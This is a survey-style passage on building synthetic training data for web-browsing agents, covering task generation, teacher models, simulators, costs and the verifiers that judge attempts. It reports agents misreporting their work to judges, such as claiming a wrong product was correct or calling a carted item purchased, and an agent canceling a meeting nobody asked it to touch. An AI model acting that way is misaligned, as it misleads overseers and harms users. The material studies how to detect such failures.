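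SynthAgent first groups the clickable elements on a page by purpose, such as search, shopping or account settings. An average page has about six groups. The software tries up to two unvisited elements from each group, so a long list of products cannot keep it from trying a single settings link. A model then proposes a task based on each result. While an agent attempts the task, a model changes the task only if the page lacks something it mentions, it lacks a necessary detail, or the agent is stuck. Afterward, a model reviews the whole trajectory and deletes steps that no longer contribute to the final task.

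Wang, Liang and colleagues generated up to 500 demonstrations for each of five sites and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, which raised its success rate from 8.8 to 20.8 percent. Training on data from OS-Genesis instead raised it from 8.8 to 13.3 percent, while training on data from their version of Explorer lowered it to 4.4 percent. Leaving out the grouping, the task changes or the step deletion lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 4.9 points. With 226 test tasks, that is a difference of 8 to 11 tasks for each part, too few to tell which part matters most.

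Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) object in *SynWeaver* that SynthAgent often rewrites a task to match the steps the agent took, so that it reads like a procedure. A user would ask for the cheapest blue kettle, but a rewritten task might be to open the kitchen menu, choose kettles, apply the blue filter and sort by price. An agent trained on such tasks gets less practice in working out the steps itself. SynWeaver first builds a map of the site, and later revises the task and the steps together when they conflict. It beat SynthAgent by 3.10 points (7 tasks) on WebArena.

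*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on exploration. Its software starts at the homepage and works through the site level by level, keeping a queue of pages still to visit and opening menus to find hidden options. It tries to cover all the fixed parts of a page, such as the search box, but only samples content that changes, because one forum's page works much like another's. The model then writes each task from the whole path that led to a page, and the agent receives this path as a hint when it attempts the task.

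The second attempt matters because exploration paths contain detours. In one case, the software searched for a post about Spider-Man, edited it, commented on it and replied to a comment. A model then wrote the task of viewing all the comments, for which the agent needed only to search for the post and read the page. On the forum site, a model trained on raw exploration paths solved 11.54 percent of the tasks, while one trained on the second attempts solved 34.62 percent.

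Across four sites, the model completed 47 of 194 tasks (24.23 percent) when trained on AutoSurfer's data and 38 (19.59 percent) when trained on SynthAgent's. The difference could be partly due to chance. AutoSurfer's tasks were also somewhat more varied, scoring 0.777 to SynthAgent's 0.746 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the filters leave out

These systems avoid many of the same parts of the web. InSTA's prompt rules out tasks that need an account or change anything on a website. Tang and colleagues exclude registration, logins and payments, as do Faisal and colleagues. Explorer's agent stops when it meets a login prompt, a payment request or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors). This is sensible because an unsupervised agent should not spend money or open accounts on real sites. But paying a bill, answering an email, moving an appointment and returning a purchase usually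 require a login.

The effect on a corpus is easy to write down. Let $q_k$ be the share of users' requests that are of kind $k$, and let $s_k$ be the share of such tasks that survive every filter. Even if the task generator matched real demand perfectly, the share of kind $k$ in the corpus would be

$$p_k=\frac{q_k s_k}{\sum_j q_j s_j}$$

Suppose half of all requests are look-ups, 30 percent involve filling in a form and 20 percent need a login, with survival rates of 30, 10 and 0 percent respectively. Look-ups then make up 83 percent of the corpus, forms 17 percent and logins 0 percent. Generating ten times as many tasks does not change these shares.

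Real corpora lean toward look-up tasks. In *WebAnything* (2026), 77.8 percent of the 6,172 accepted tasks involve finding information. A model assigned the labels, and a task could have several, so some of these tasks also involve other actions.

A task can name an action that its demonstration never completes. Explorer's sample tasks include purchasing a sofa from IKEA, but the agent has instructions to stop at payment requests, so the demonstration presumably ends before the purchase. If the verifier accepts it, the trained agent may learn to report a purchase as complete when it has only reached the checkout.

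Sites that block automated visitors are also lost from the data. Trabucco and colleagues discarded every demonstration in which a site had blocked the agent or shown it a CAPTCHA. Benchmarks can have the same gap, since *Back to Basics* left out nine Online-Mind2Web sites that blocked the researchers' network. Someone running an agent on a home connection may be able to open these sites, but neither the training data nor the benchmark would show how the agent behaves there.

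Synthetic environments can include logins and payments because no real account or money is at stake, but they lack the variety of the live web because someone has to build each environment.

### Languages, regions and real requests

Most evidence on language is about how agents perform, with little about what their training data contained. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), agents did best in English on almost every capability, with the largest drops in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They did worse in other languages partly because they did not allow for the different forms a name can take in another script. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the least affected. The benchmark tests tool-using agents in general, so it is only indirect evidence about web agents. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests web agents more directly, on six working websites that include a railway ticketing system and a government portal.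 The websites and the same 450 tasks are available in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic.

Developers' methods for selecting sites probably add a regional bias. PageRank favors sites with many incoming links, which a local clinic or town hall is unlikely to have. Keeping only the sites that the developers' servers can open will drop services that accept visitors only from another country. Tang and colleagues varied the language settings of their browsers, which changes how some sites look but does not add local ones.

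Developers could correct for these gaps if they knew what users ask for, but the evidence is limited. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that they focus on US-based platforms. The studies show more use in richer countries but reveal little about which environments agents work in. The shares $q_k$ in the formula above are therefore largely unknown.

Real requests also differ in how people phrase them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an agent were unsure how much detail to give, and some wrote very long instructions to keep the agent from going astray. InSTA's prompt asks for a specific task in no more than 20 words, which rules out such long instructions and discourages vague ones. Awadallah and colleagues deliberately vary the phrasing. They also keep ambiguous tasks if a model judges them realistic, because users often leave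 out details.

Making tasks harder can make them less realistic. Huang and colleagues asked people to rate 20 tasks from each of several collections on a scale from 1 to 3. AgentTrek's tasks scored 1.98 for realism and 1.23 for complexity, while GTA's scored 1.53 and 2.35. GTA picks two related pages and has a model write a question that requires both. One of these questions asks for the combined price of two pairs of football cleats and which pair has the higher customer rating. A shopper might compare the ratings but would rarely need the combined price.

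*K-BrowseComp* (2026) compares model-written questions about Korean websites with a set that people had verified. The two sets had a similar mix of reasoning types but differed in subject matter and wording. The researchers kept a generated question only if two models failed to answer it, which may explain some of the difference.

### Many sites or many tasks per site

The collections differ enormously in how they spread their effort. Tang and colleagues compiled the figures for AgentTrek and NNetNav:

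| Collection | Websites | Trajectories | Trajectories per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserForge, before filtering | about 200,000 | 203,238 | 1 |
| InSTA, before filtering | about 150,000 | about 150,000 | 1 |
| Explorer | about 49,000 | 94,000 | about 2 |
| AgentTrek | 127 | 10,398 | about 82 |
| NNetNav | 20 | 10,272 | about 514 |
| SynthAgent | 5 | up to 2,500 | up to 500 |

A broad collection with one task per site shows the agent many different layouts, but rarely more than the most obvious features of each site. Collecting many tasks on a few sites covers settings, filters and menus, but the agent may learn habits that work only on those sites.

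Trabucco and colleagues offer evidence for using a wide range of websites. They trained agents on all the human demonstrations in Mind2Web or WebLINX, with and without data from InSTA. The added data made little difference on the benchmarks' own tests. On 500 demonstrations from other websites, it raised step accuracy by 156 percent for agents trained on Mind2Web and 149 percent for those trained on WebLINX. However, those 500 demonstrations also came from InSTA, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with how InSTA's agent works.

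Training in depth on a few sites can also improve an agent's performance on others. The model that Wang, Liang and colleagues trained on five sites improved from 14.3 to 23.6 percent on Online-Mind2Web, averaged over three judges, although none of its training data came from that benchmark's sites. Awadallah and colleagues argue that varied environments matter more than the amount of data, but they also say that shallow environments add little however many trajectories they yield.

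The right balance depends on the purpose. A company that wants a small model for its own website doesn't need breadth. Faisal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four sites. Together these models scored 23.71 percent, compared with 24.23 percent for one model trained on all four sites, a difference of one task.

A general-purpose agent needs variety in its tasks as well as its sites, and a model left to choose tasks freely tends to repeat itself. Awadallah and colleagues therefore fix the website, the difficulty, the style of phrasing, the kind of interaction with the user, and whether the task is possible before the model writes anything. The model then picks a goal and a type of user, such as a student or a busy professional, to suit the site. A coverage tracker counts how many tasks fall into each category.

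Developers can use these counts to steer the next batch. Suppose there are $N$ tasks so far and the next batch will have $m$. If category $k$ has $n_k$ tasks and should make up a share $\pi_k$ of the total, a simple rule is to draw from it with a probability proportional to

$$w_k=\max\bigl(0,\;\pi_k(N+m)-n_k\bigr)$$

Suppose, for example, that a developer wants equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks and has 500, 300 and 100 so far. The next batch of 300 will bring the total to 1,200, so the target is 400 of each. Easy is already over its target, while medium is 100 short and hard is 300 short. The next batch should therefore be a quarter medium and three quarters hard.

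If the tracker counts proposed tasks rather than finished demonstrations, it can miss an imbalance in the corpus. Suppose a teacher model completes 90 percent of easy tasks, 70 percent of medium ones and 40 percent of hard ones. Equal numbers of proposals at each difficulty then produce a corpus in which only 20 percent of the demonstrations are hard. The tracker also covers only the categories its designers thought to include. If no category records whether a task needs a login, the counts can look balanced even when the corpus contains no logins.

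## Having a model carry out the tasks

In the largest collections, a model now carries out the tasks on the websites, and it is usually far bigger than the agent that will learn from it. Gupta and colleagues found that training on 2,700 model-made demonstrations gave a WebVoyager score of 53.0 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for training on 2,700 human recordings of the same tasks.

Microsoft's Fara project has published two versions of its system for producing such demonstrations. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, FaraGen, which produced 145,603 accepted trajectories, totalling about a million steps, on some 70,000 websites. Its successor, FaraGen1.5, supplied most of the training data for the Fara-1.5 agents in 2026.

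### From a team of agents to a single one

FaraGen divides the work between two models. The WebSurfer operates the browser, using the accessibility tree and a screenshot with boxes drawn around the page's elements. The Orchestrator plans the task and supervises the WebSurfer. After every action, it records whether the action had its intended effect, whether the WebSurfer is stuck in a loop, whether the task is finished, and what to do next. It also records whether the WebSurfer has reached a critical point, a step that requires the user's permission or information, such as paying or submitting a form. In the flight example, if the WebSurfer clicks the "next month" arrow and the calendar doesn't move, the Orchestrator marks the click as failed and can ask for another attempt or change the plan.

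The Orchestrator also decides when to stop. If the WebSurfer declares the task finished too early, the Orchestrator tells it to continue. At a critical point the run must end, so the software disables every action except stopping, and the WebSurfer has to explain in its own words why it can't continue. The student later trains on that explanation, which Awadallah and colleagues hope will help it recognize critical points on unfamiliar sites.

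Supervision matters most in long tasks. In tasks that involved shopping for three to seven items, up to 25 percent of completed trajectories were discarded because the agent had repeated itself too often, compared with 7.5 percent for a single item. A series of improvements to the basic version of the team raised its success rate on WebVoyager tasks from 33 to 60 percent, and about half of that gain came from using stronger models in the WebSurfer role.

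FaraGen1.5 uses a single agent, built on GPT-5.4, for the whole job. This raised the success rate on the same Online-Mind2Web tasks from 67 to 83 percent. Awadallah and colleagues made the change partly because the student is also a single model. In the earlier team, the WebSurfer wrote its thoughts in response to the Orchestrator's instructions, and the student never sees those instructions. A single agent is also easier to upgrade when a better model comes out.

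The 16-point gain may not come from using one agent instead of two, because GPT-5.4 is also newer than the models in the original team. Gupta and colleagues got the opposite result with MolmoWeb's data. In their team, a planner sets the next subgoal, an operator has up to five steps to reach it, and a verifier checks the five latest screenshots. The team scored 78.5 percent on WebVoyager, while the operator alone scored 74.4 percent. But the operator alone scored 85.6 percent when it could take 100 steps instead of 30, so extra steps raised its score more than adding the planner and verifier did.

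### A simulated user, and a gate to restrain it

Users often leave out details, and an agent trained without examples of asking questions tends to guess. FaraGen1.5 includes a user simulator, a language model that plays the person who gave the task and supplies missing details when the agent asks for them. Once the agent judges the task complete, the simulator can accept the result or add a related request, such as checking whether the headphones it found are available on Amazon. These follow-up requests are the main source of multi-turn conversations in the training data.

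A cooperative simulated user can cause real harm on a live website. If the agent asks for a name and email address to open an account, and the simulator makes them up, the agent may open a real account under a false name. A separate language model therefore reads each question before the simulator can reply. It allows questions about filters, sorting and preferences. If the question concerns a login, a checkout, a message, a public post, a subscription or the last step of a booking, the software ends the run and discards the trajectory. It also stores the reason for each decision so that the researchers can check which questions are allowed and which end the run.

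The gate covers only the agent's questions. The follow-up requests come from a different prompt, which forbids tasks that require a purchase but gives "purchase it" as an example of a good follow-up. If a follow-up asks for a purchase, the remaining protection is the solver's own rule against irreversible actions on live sites.

Because of these precautions, the data has no examples of FaraGen crossing a critical point without simulated approval. Awadallah and colleagues warn that the resulting agent, Fara-7B, may not behave as expected after crossing one.

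### Working copies of websites

FaraGen1.5 fills part of this gap with six synthetic environments, which are working websites the researchers fully control. They cover email, calendars, scheduling, media streaming, marketplaces and managing machine-learning experiments.

To build an imitation site, people first record themselves using a real site of the same kind. A coding agent, GitHub Copilot, turns the recordings into a specification and then writes the pages, the server and the database. It also writes a script that fills the database with data about an invented person. The email site, for example, contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with meeting invitations, project threads and recurring colleagues. The first version usually has missing features and buttons that do nothing. People try it and report the faults, and after three to five rounds it behaves like the site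 in the recordings.

A model then writes the tasks. It has direct access to the pages and the database, so it can refer to messages and meetings that exist. An agent can practice logging in, sending emails and confirming bookings. The software resets the database after each attempt, so mistakes such as deleting a mailbox or booking the wrong room have no lasting effect.

Control of the database also makes it easier to see what the agent did. Suppose the task is to move Thursday's project meeting from 2 to 3 p.m. The software compares the database before and after the attempt and lists every difference:

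```
table    row   column   before             after
events   118   start    2026-03-12 14:00   2026-03-12 15:00
events   131   status   accepted           canceled
```

Row 118 is the change the user wanted. Row 131 shows that the agent also canceled another meeting, which a judge looking at the final screenshot could easily miss. For a task that only requires finding information, the software compares the agent's answer with one computed in advance.

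Fara-7B, which had trained only on open websites, succeeded on 18.8 percent of new tasks in the six environments. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 succeeded on 71.8 percent, and its teacher on 79.4 percent. Fara-1.5 had already trained on these websites, though not on these tasks, so the results show that it can learn these sites. They don't show how well it would do on someone's real mailbox.

Awadallah and colleagues tested whether training on copies of websites helps a model on the live sites. They copied four sites from WebVoyager (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub). A model trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites solved 73.4 percent of the tasks on the live sites, and 83.4 percent after additional training on the copies. They did not compare it with a model given the same amount of extra training on other sites, so some of the gain may come from extra training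 in general. WebVoyager also consists mainly of look-up tasks, whereas the best reason to build copies is to teach tasks that need a login. Few studies have tested whether those skills transfer to real accounts.

### Simulators that invent the pages

Building one website with a coding agent and several rounds of human review takes a lot of work. A learned simulator avoids this because it replaces the website with a model that writes each page as the agent needs it. When the agent clicks "Search", for example, the simulator produces the accessibility tree of a plausible results page.

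Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained simulators with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 1.06 million trajectories. Some came from agents carrying out tasks, but 293,000 came from crawlers that took random actions on ordinary websites. A random click is a poor demonstration for an agent, but it is useful here because the simulator only has to learn what happens next. Given the instruction $I$ and all the pages $s$ and actions $a$ so far, it predicts the next page:

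$$s_{t+1}\sim P_\theta(\,\cdot\mid I,s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)$$

This is the reverse of the web agent's training, which penalizes errors in the actions but not in the pages.

To produce demonstrations, a model makes a concrete task vague, so that "book a flight to London on March 15" becomes booking a flight to somewhere at some time. An agent pursues the vague goal in the simulator, and a model rewrites the task to fit what the agent found. The agent then attempts the new concrete task, and the researchers keep the successful attempts. After training on 8,000 such trajectories, an 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 9.8 to 20.7 percent on WebArena, and a 14-billion-parameter agent from 15.1 to 24.3 percent. WebArena runs on working software, so the skills the agents learned on invented pages carried over to functioning ones.

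However, Xiao and colleagues admit that the simulator tends to produce overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. If the agent clicks "Confirm booking" with the passenger's name missing, a real site would show an error, but the simulator may show a confirmation. A judge may then accept the trajectory because it shows a confirmed booking. In a synthetic environment, the database would not contain the booking.

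Invented pages do allow an agent to try several actions from the same point, which is awkward on a live site where a click may be hard to undo. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *WebSynthesis*, use this for a tree search. From each simulated page, the agent proposes at least three actions. The simulator predicts where each leads, and a reward model scores the result. The search next explores the action $C$ with the highest value of

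$$U_C=v_C+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

where $v_C$ is the average score of that branch so far, $n_C$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $n_P$ is the number of visits to the page before it, and $\epsilon$ sets how strongly the search favors neglected branches. Take a page with 10 visits and $\epsilon=0.5$. A branch with an average score of 0.7 after 7 visits gets 0.99, and a branch with an average of 0.5 after 2 visits gets 1.04. The search tries the less promising branch next because it knows less about it.

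To keep the invented website consistent, the software stores each page under its address and reuses it when the agent returns. But a shopping cart keeps the same address after the agent adds an item, so the stored page may be out of date.

An agent trained on about 4,000 of these trajectories solved 20.15 percent of its test tasks at least once in three tries. An agent trained on 7,400 trajectories from OS-Genesis solved 18.66 percent, and one trained on 20,000 from AgentTrek solved 11.94 percent. The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, in which case the first agent solved two more tasks than the OS-Genesis agent. Gao and colleagues also gave their agent preliminary training in reading page code, and found that the same training improved the OS-Genesis agent by 33.4 percent. The simulated pages may therefore account for little of the lead.

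### Teachers that read the page code

Gemini 3 Flash, the teacher model, produced most of MolmoWeb's model-made trajectories by carrying out tasks on real websites. It works from the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, and software converts its recordings into screenshots and coordinates for the student model. This method produced about 70,000 trajectories, and a team of agents with a planner and a verifier added 35,000.

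The teacher has the easier task, which probably makes its demonstrations more direct. But the student may have to reproduce choices based on information it can't see. If the tree labels an unmarked icon "Compare fares", the teacher can click it because of the label, while the student has to learn what the icon means from the click alone. The 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb scored 7.4 points below its teacher on WebVoyager and 9.5 points below it on Online-Mind2Web. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to both the student's smaller size and its harder input.

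Another 16,000 trajectories were recorded without a model choosing the actions. The software first mapped 500 popular websites by following links up to four levels deep from each homepage. A language model picked which links to explore. A simple program then replayed paths through the map. At each step, it found the next link in the accessibility tree, scrolled until the link was visible and clicked it. The step had worked if the browser arrived at the expected address. Finally, a language model wrote an instruction that fit the path.

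These recordings are cheap and easy to check, but they contain only scrolling and clicking on links. An agent can learn from them how to find a shoe store's returns policy, but not how to choose a pair of shoes. Gupta and colleagues used them for 2 percent of the training mixture.

### Demonstrations that the student can copy

A strong teacher model can finish a task in ways that are useless as lessons for the student. On some flight sites, for example, it could skip the search form by writing a web address that already contains the cities, dates and number of stops. The demonstration would be correct, but it would leave out the calendar and filters that the student needs to practice. FaraGen1.5 therefore forbids the teacher to build such addresses. The student would also have had trouble with them, because its harness shows it each page's address without the search terms at the end. To keep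 the demonstrations useful to the student, the teacher's tools also mirror the student's list of actions.

Because of the ban, the student learns a slower route even where using an address would be quickest and most reliable. Awadallah and colleagues accept this drawback because a smaller model that gets a long address slightly wrong may not reach a useful page.

The student trains on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its clicks. When developers combine several teachers, the reasoning comes in several styles, and the student can't predict which style comes next, just as it can't predict the crowdworkers' uneven scrolling. BrowserForge reduces this problem by rewriting all the reasoning in one style.

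The model underlying Fara-1.5 can reason at length before it answers, but switching this on made the agent slower and hardly improved its results. Awadallah and colleagues suspect that the teacher's short thoughts are better than the longer ones the student would produce by itself.

### Better teachers and more data

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, studied the choice of teacher. Their system, Agent-as-Annotators, uses language models in place of the people who build a data set. One model designs the tasks, one carries them out and one checks the results. They generated 3,000 tasks on WebArena's six sites, and Gemini 3 Pro carried them out. Training on the 2,322 accepted trajectories raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 31.0 to 41.5 percent on separate WebArena tasks. Its score also rose from 33.3 to 51.5 percent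 on WorkArena, a benchmark built on business software that the student had never seen.

They then trained an older 8-billion-parameter student on data from three different teachers:

| Teacher | Teacher's success on the generated tasks, by site | Training examples | Student's WebArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 to 85 percent | 16,353 | 36.2 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 to 68 percent | 14,859 | 27.0 percent |
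| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 to 46 percent | 10,943 | 24.9 percent |

Lù and Reddy conclude that the quality of the teacher matters more than the quantity of data, noting that Flash can produce 22,707 examples, more than Gemini 3 Pro. But that figure is for Flash with a high reasoning budget. The student in the table learned from Flash with a reduced budget, which produced the fewest examples of the three. The student's low score could reflect either worse data or less of it.

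The comparison between the two Pro models is more convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied only 9 percent fewer examples than Gemini 3 Pro, yet its student scored 9.2 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer and slightly better at WebArena (53.8 percent against 51.2 percent). A developer therefore can't pick a teacher from a leaderboard and has to try it on the tasks in question. However, Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the tasks and judged the attempts, which may have favored its own work.

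More data from the same source brought diminishing returns. The 9-billion-parameter student scored 32.0 percent with 285 trajectories, 37.0 percent with 715, 40.2 percent with 1,430 and 41.5 percent with all 2,322. At a larger scale, Gupta and colleagues similarly got 63.2 percent on WebVoyager with a tenth of an earlier version of their data and 68.5 percent with the full set.

The most surprising result is that the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded more often on all six sites, by 3 to 12 points, when it had a reduced reasoning budget, the amount of thinking it may do before it acts. The effect on the student was larger. It scored 41.5 percent after learning from the teacher with the reduced budget and 24.4 percent after learning from the one with the high budget. Before any of this training, it scored 31.0 percent.

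The two sets were almost the same size and contained only trajectories that the judge had accepted, so the teacher's success rate can't explain much of the gap. Lù and Reddy suggest that a model with a large budget does more of its thinking out of sight and writes down only a summary. The student can learn only from the text it receives, and the summary leaves out the steps that led to the action.

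A further test supports the idea that the student needs the complete reasoning. When Lù and Reddy removed the reasoning entirely, the student's score fell from 41.5 to 33.6 percent. Cutting each passage off lowered the score even more, to 31.0 percent with a 500-character limit and 26.8 percent with a 250-character limit, presumably because the student learned to break off its own sentences.

### What an accepted trajectory costs

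Published costs are hard to compare because some count every attempt and others only the successes. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and a share $y$ of attempts passes the filter, each accepted trajectory costs

$$C=\frac{c}{y}$$

Each attempt in Explorer cost 15 cents, but only about 54 percent of attempts (94,000 of 175,000) succeeded. Including the money spent on failed attempts, each successful demonstration cost 28 cents, as Pahuja and colleagues reported.

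The cost of FaraGen is usually put at about 1 dollar per verified trajectory. Awadallah and colleagues estimated this by counting the tokens in 600 trajectories, which averaged about 19 steps, and multiplying by the prices of different models. Each trajectory cost 59 cents with o4-mini, 1.08 dollars with o3 and 1.00 dollar with GPT-5. Checking the result accounted for only about 5 cents of the GPT-5 figure. It is unclear whether the estimate includes failed attempts, which matters a great deal because FaraGen's yield varied from 43 percent to 3 percent.

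The table below assumes that a full attempt costs 1 dollar. The first cost column counts failed attempts at full price. But many runs ended early because of an error, so the last column counts each failure at 25 cents, using $C=1+0.25\,(1-y)/y$.

| Kind of task | Average actions when successful | Yield | Cost if failures cost $1 | Cost if failures cost $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks found by exploring ClueWeb22 sites | 5 | 43% | $2.33 | $1.33 |
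| Comparing prices | 32 | 33% | $3.03 | $1.51 |
| Shopping for 3 to 7 items | 51 | 21% | $4.76 | $1.94 |
| Flights, with hosted browsers | 25 | 11% | $9.09 | $3.02 |
| Flights, without hosted browsers | 21 | 3% | $33.33 | $9.08 |

A 5-step look-up costs much less than a dollar to attempt and a 51-step shopping trip costs more, so the true differences in cost between tasks are probably greater. This gives developers a financial reason to collect easy tasks. More than 100,000 of FaraGen's final trajectories came from exploring random sites, and at most about 1,000 came from flight searches with hosted browsers.

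The two flight rows also show that hosted browsers, like better models, can lower the cost. The browsers came from Browserbase, which runs browser sessions for automated agents. They more than tripled the yield for flights and raised it from 9 to 35 percent for buying a single item.

At these prices, models are not dramatically cheaper than people. FaraGen costs about 5 cents a step (1 dollar for 19 steps). MolmoWeb's crowdworkers cost roughly 6 to 12 cents a step (an estimated 1.25 to 2.50 dollars for 21 steps), not counting training and review. The larger advantage is speed. FaraGen completed 600 trajectories an hour with 160 browsers running in parallel, and no one had to recruit or supervise workers.

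### Training on another company's model

Many of these students learned from someone else's model. Fara's teachers run on OpenAI's models, and MolmoWeb and Agent-as-Annotators rely mainly on Google's Gemini. The standard terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict customers from using output to develop competing models. Whether a small browser agent counts as a competing model is open to interpretation, since it does only one of the many things its teacher can do. A large customer may also have negotiated different terms.

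Gupta and colleagues state that they avoided distillation (training one model on another's output) from proprietary web agents that work from screenshots. Their main teacher is also a proprietary model, but it chose actions from the accessibility tree. This difference supports their scientific point that a student can learn to use screenshots without copying an agent that already does. It would matter less under a contract that covers all of the teacher's output, regardless of input.

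Microsoft released the Fara-1.5 models under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, but a student's developer can't waive conditions set by the teacher's developer. However, someone who downloads a public set of trajectories may never have agreed to the teacher's terms, so a contract with the original customer offers limited control once the data is public. A developer can avoid these questions by choosing a teacher whose license permits training on its output, though such a teacher may be weaker.

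## Deciding which attempts to keep

A teacher's attempts include many failures, which the student would copy along with the successes. Developers therefore generate more attempts than they need and train only on those that a verifier accepts, a method called rejection sampling.

A verifier can mistakenly accept a failed attempt, which puts a bad example into the training data, or reject a successful one, which wastes a good example. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects.

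### Rules, databases and judges

The verifier that takes the least computation is a fixed rule. Tang and colleagues discard any run that doesn't end with the action "finish" or whose actions are malformed. This removes crashed runs but doesn't check whether the agent completed its task, such as finding the right flight. Benchmarks such as WebArena have a separate rule for each task, which often compares the agent's answer with a stored one. These rules can be too literal. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and its rule rejects the correct answer, Acadia National Park, if the agent gives it in a full sentence.

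In a synthetic environment, a language model can read a comparison of the database before and after an attempt, and check that the attempt made the changes the task required and no others. Awadallah and colleagues report that this gives less noisy verdicts than judging from screenshots, so they prefer a synthetic environment whenever a task can run in one. On a live website, the agent's developer has no access to the database.

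Most verifiers for live websites are therefore judges, language models that read the record of an attempt. Tang and colleagues apply their rule first, then have Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, judge the attempt from the task and the last three screenshots. Reading three screenshots takes little compute, but they may not show a filter that the agent set ten steps earlier.

In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation*, Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask the judge narrower questions. A model first splits the task into constraints. For a task such as finding a Paris hotel for August 2 to 3, these are the city, arrival date and departure date. The judge then checks each constraint on the final page. Showing the judge the page's web address helped, because addresses often contain the city and dates. Showing it the agent's past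 actions made it too lenient. If the agent had typed "New York", the judge often treated the text as being in the right box. When the judge could see the actions, one agent's measured success rate rose from 16.8 to 21.8 percent, and the verdicts matched human judgments less well.

The judges published with WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web also use screenshots from earlier in the attempt. The WebVoyager judge receives up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions. WebJudge, the Online-Mind2Web judge, lists the key points of the task, picks the most relevant screenshots and assesses them together with the full list of actions. It leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

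All these judges depend on what the agent recorded. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that can also gather evidence itself. If the record leaves a requirement unresolved, the verifier checks that requirement through the interface or with code.

### How agents mislead their judges

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) showed how unreliable judges were at the time. They collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five benchmarks, had experts label them, and tested 12 judges against those labels. Their main measure was precision, the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded. The best judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 percent, and a rebuilt version of the judge that NNetNav used had 52.5 percent. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision, 83.8 percent, but accepted only 55.9 percent of the successful attempts.

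The agent's own account easily misled the judges. In one task, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the correct one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Giving a judge more information didn't always help. A judge built on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5 percent with only the final screenshot and 62.1 percent when it also had the accessibility tree. When it reported an unwanted side effect, it was right only about 7 percent of the time.

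### The Universal Verifier, step by step

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (April 2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues present the Universal Verifier, a judge designed to miss less of the evidence. It scores an attempt against a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. One example task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

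The verifier first writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the attempt. Here the rubric has three criteria: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the critical point. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in the same model call, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. After writing the rubric, the current verifier does a first round of scoring from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.

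Next, a model rates every screenshot from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each criterion. In the face wash attempt, one screenshot from the middle scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last one scored the reverse. For each criterion, the verifier selects the few most relevant screenshots and extracts the evidence from them, so no single model call has to search through dozens of images from a long attempt.

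The verifier then adjusts the rubric to what the agent found, because some criteria apply only under certain conditions and others rest on false assumptions, such as a product still being on sale. A model then scores the attempt again with the adjusted rubric and the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. The face wash agent lost a point because it had written the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

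Another pass looks for side effects that nobody could have listed in a rubric beforehand. One agent, asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, also put the part in the cart. Finally, the verifier decides whether the user got what they asked for and labels each error with a code from a list of failure types. Checking an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took about 65 model calls.

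### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier reports two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task. If criterion $i$ is worth $m_i$ points, the agent earned $e_i$ of them, and $A$ is the set of criteria that apply, the score is

$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}e_i}{\sum_{i\in A}m_i}$$

For example, in one task the agent had to find the cost of reserving a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates. It earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat cost, for a score of $10/13\approx 0.77$. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have counted and the score would have been $9/9$.

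The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It differs most clearly from the process score when a website blocks the agent. For example, an agent that finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add the product to the cart can receive full process credit, but the outcome is still a failure.

They can also differ because the rubric penalizes each mistake only once. In another task, the agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands, then report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the wrong name but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, although the final answer was wrong.

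Invented criteria have the opposite effect and make a good attempt look bad. One task asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, which the user hadn't asked for. The agent failed with 5 out of 9, but passed with 5 out of 6 when the rubric was limited to the request. Rosset and colleagues say that better rubrics accounted for roughly half of the improvement in the verifier's agreement with people.

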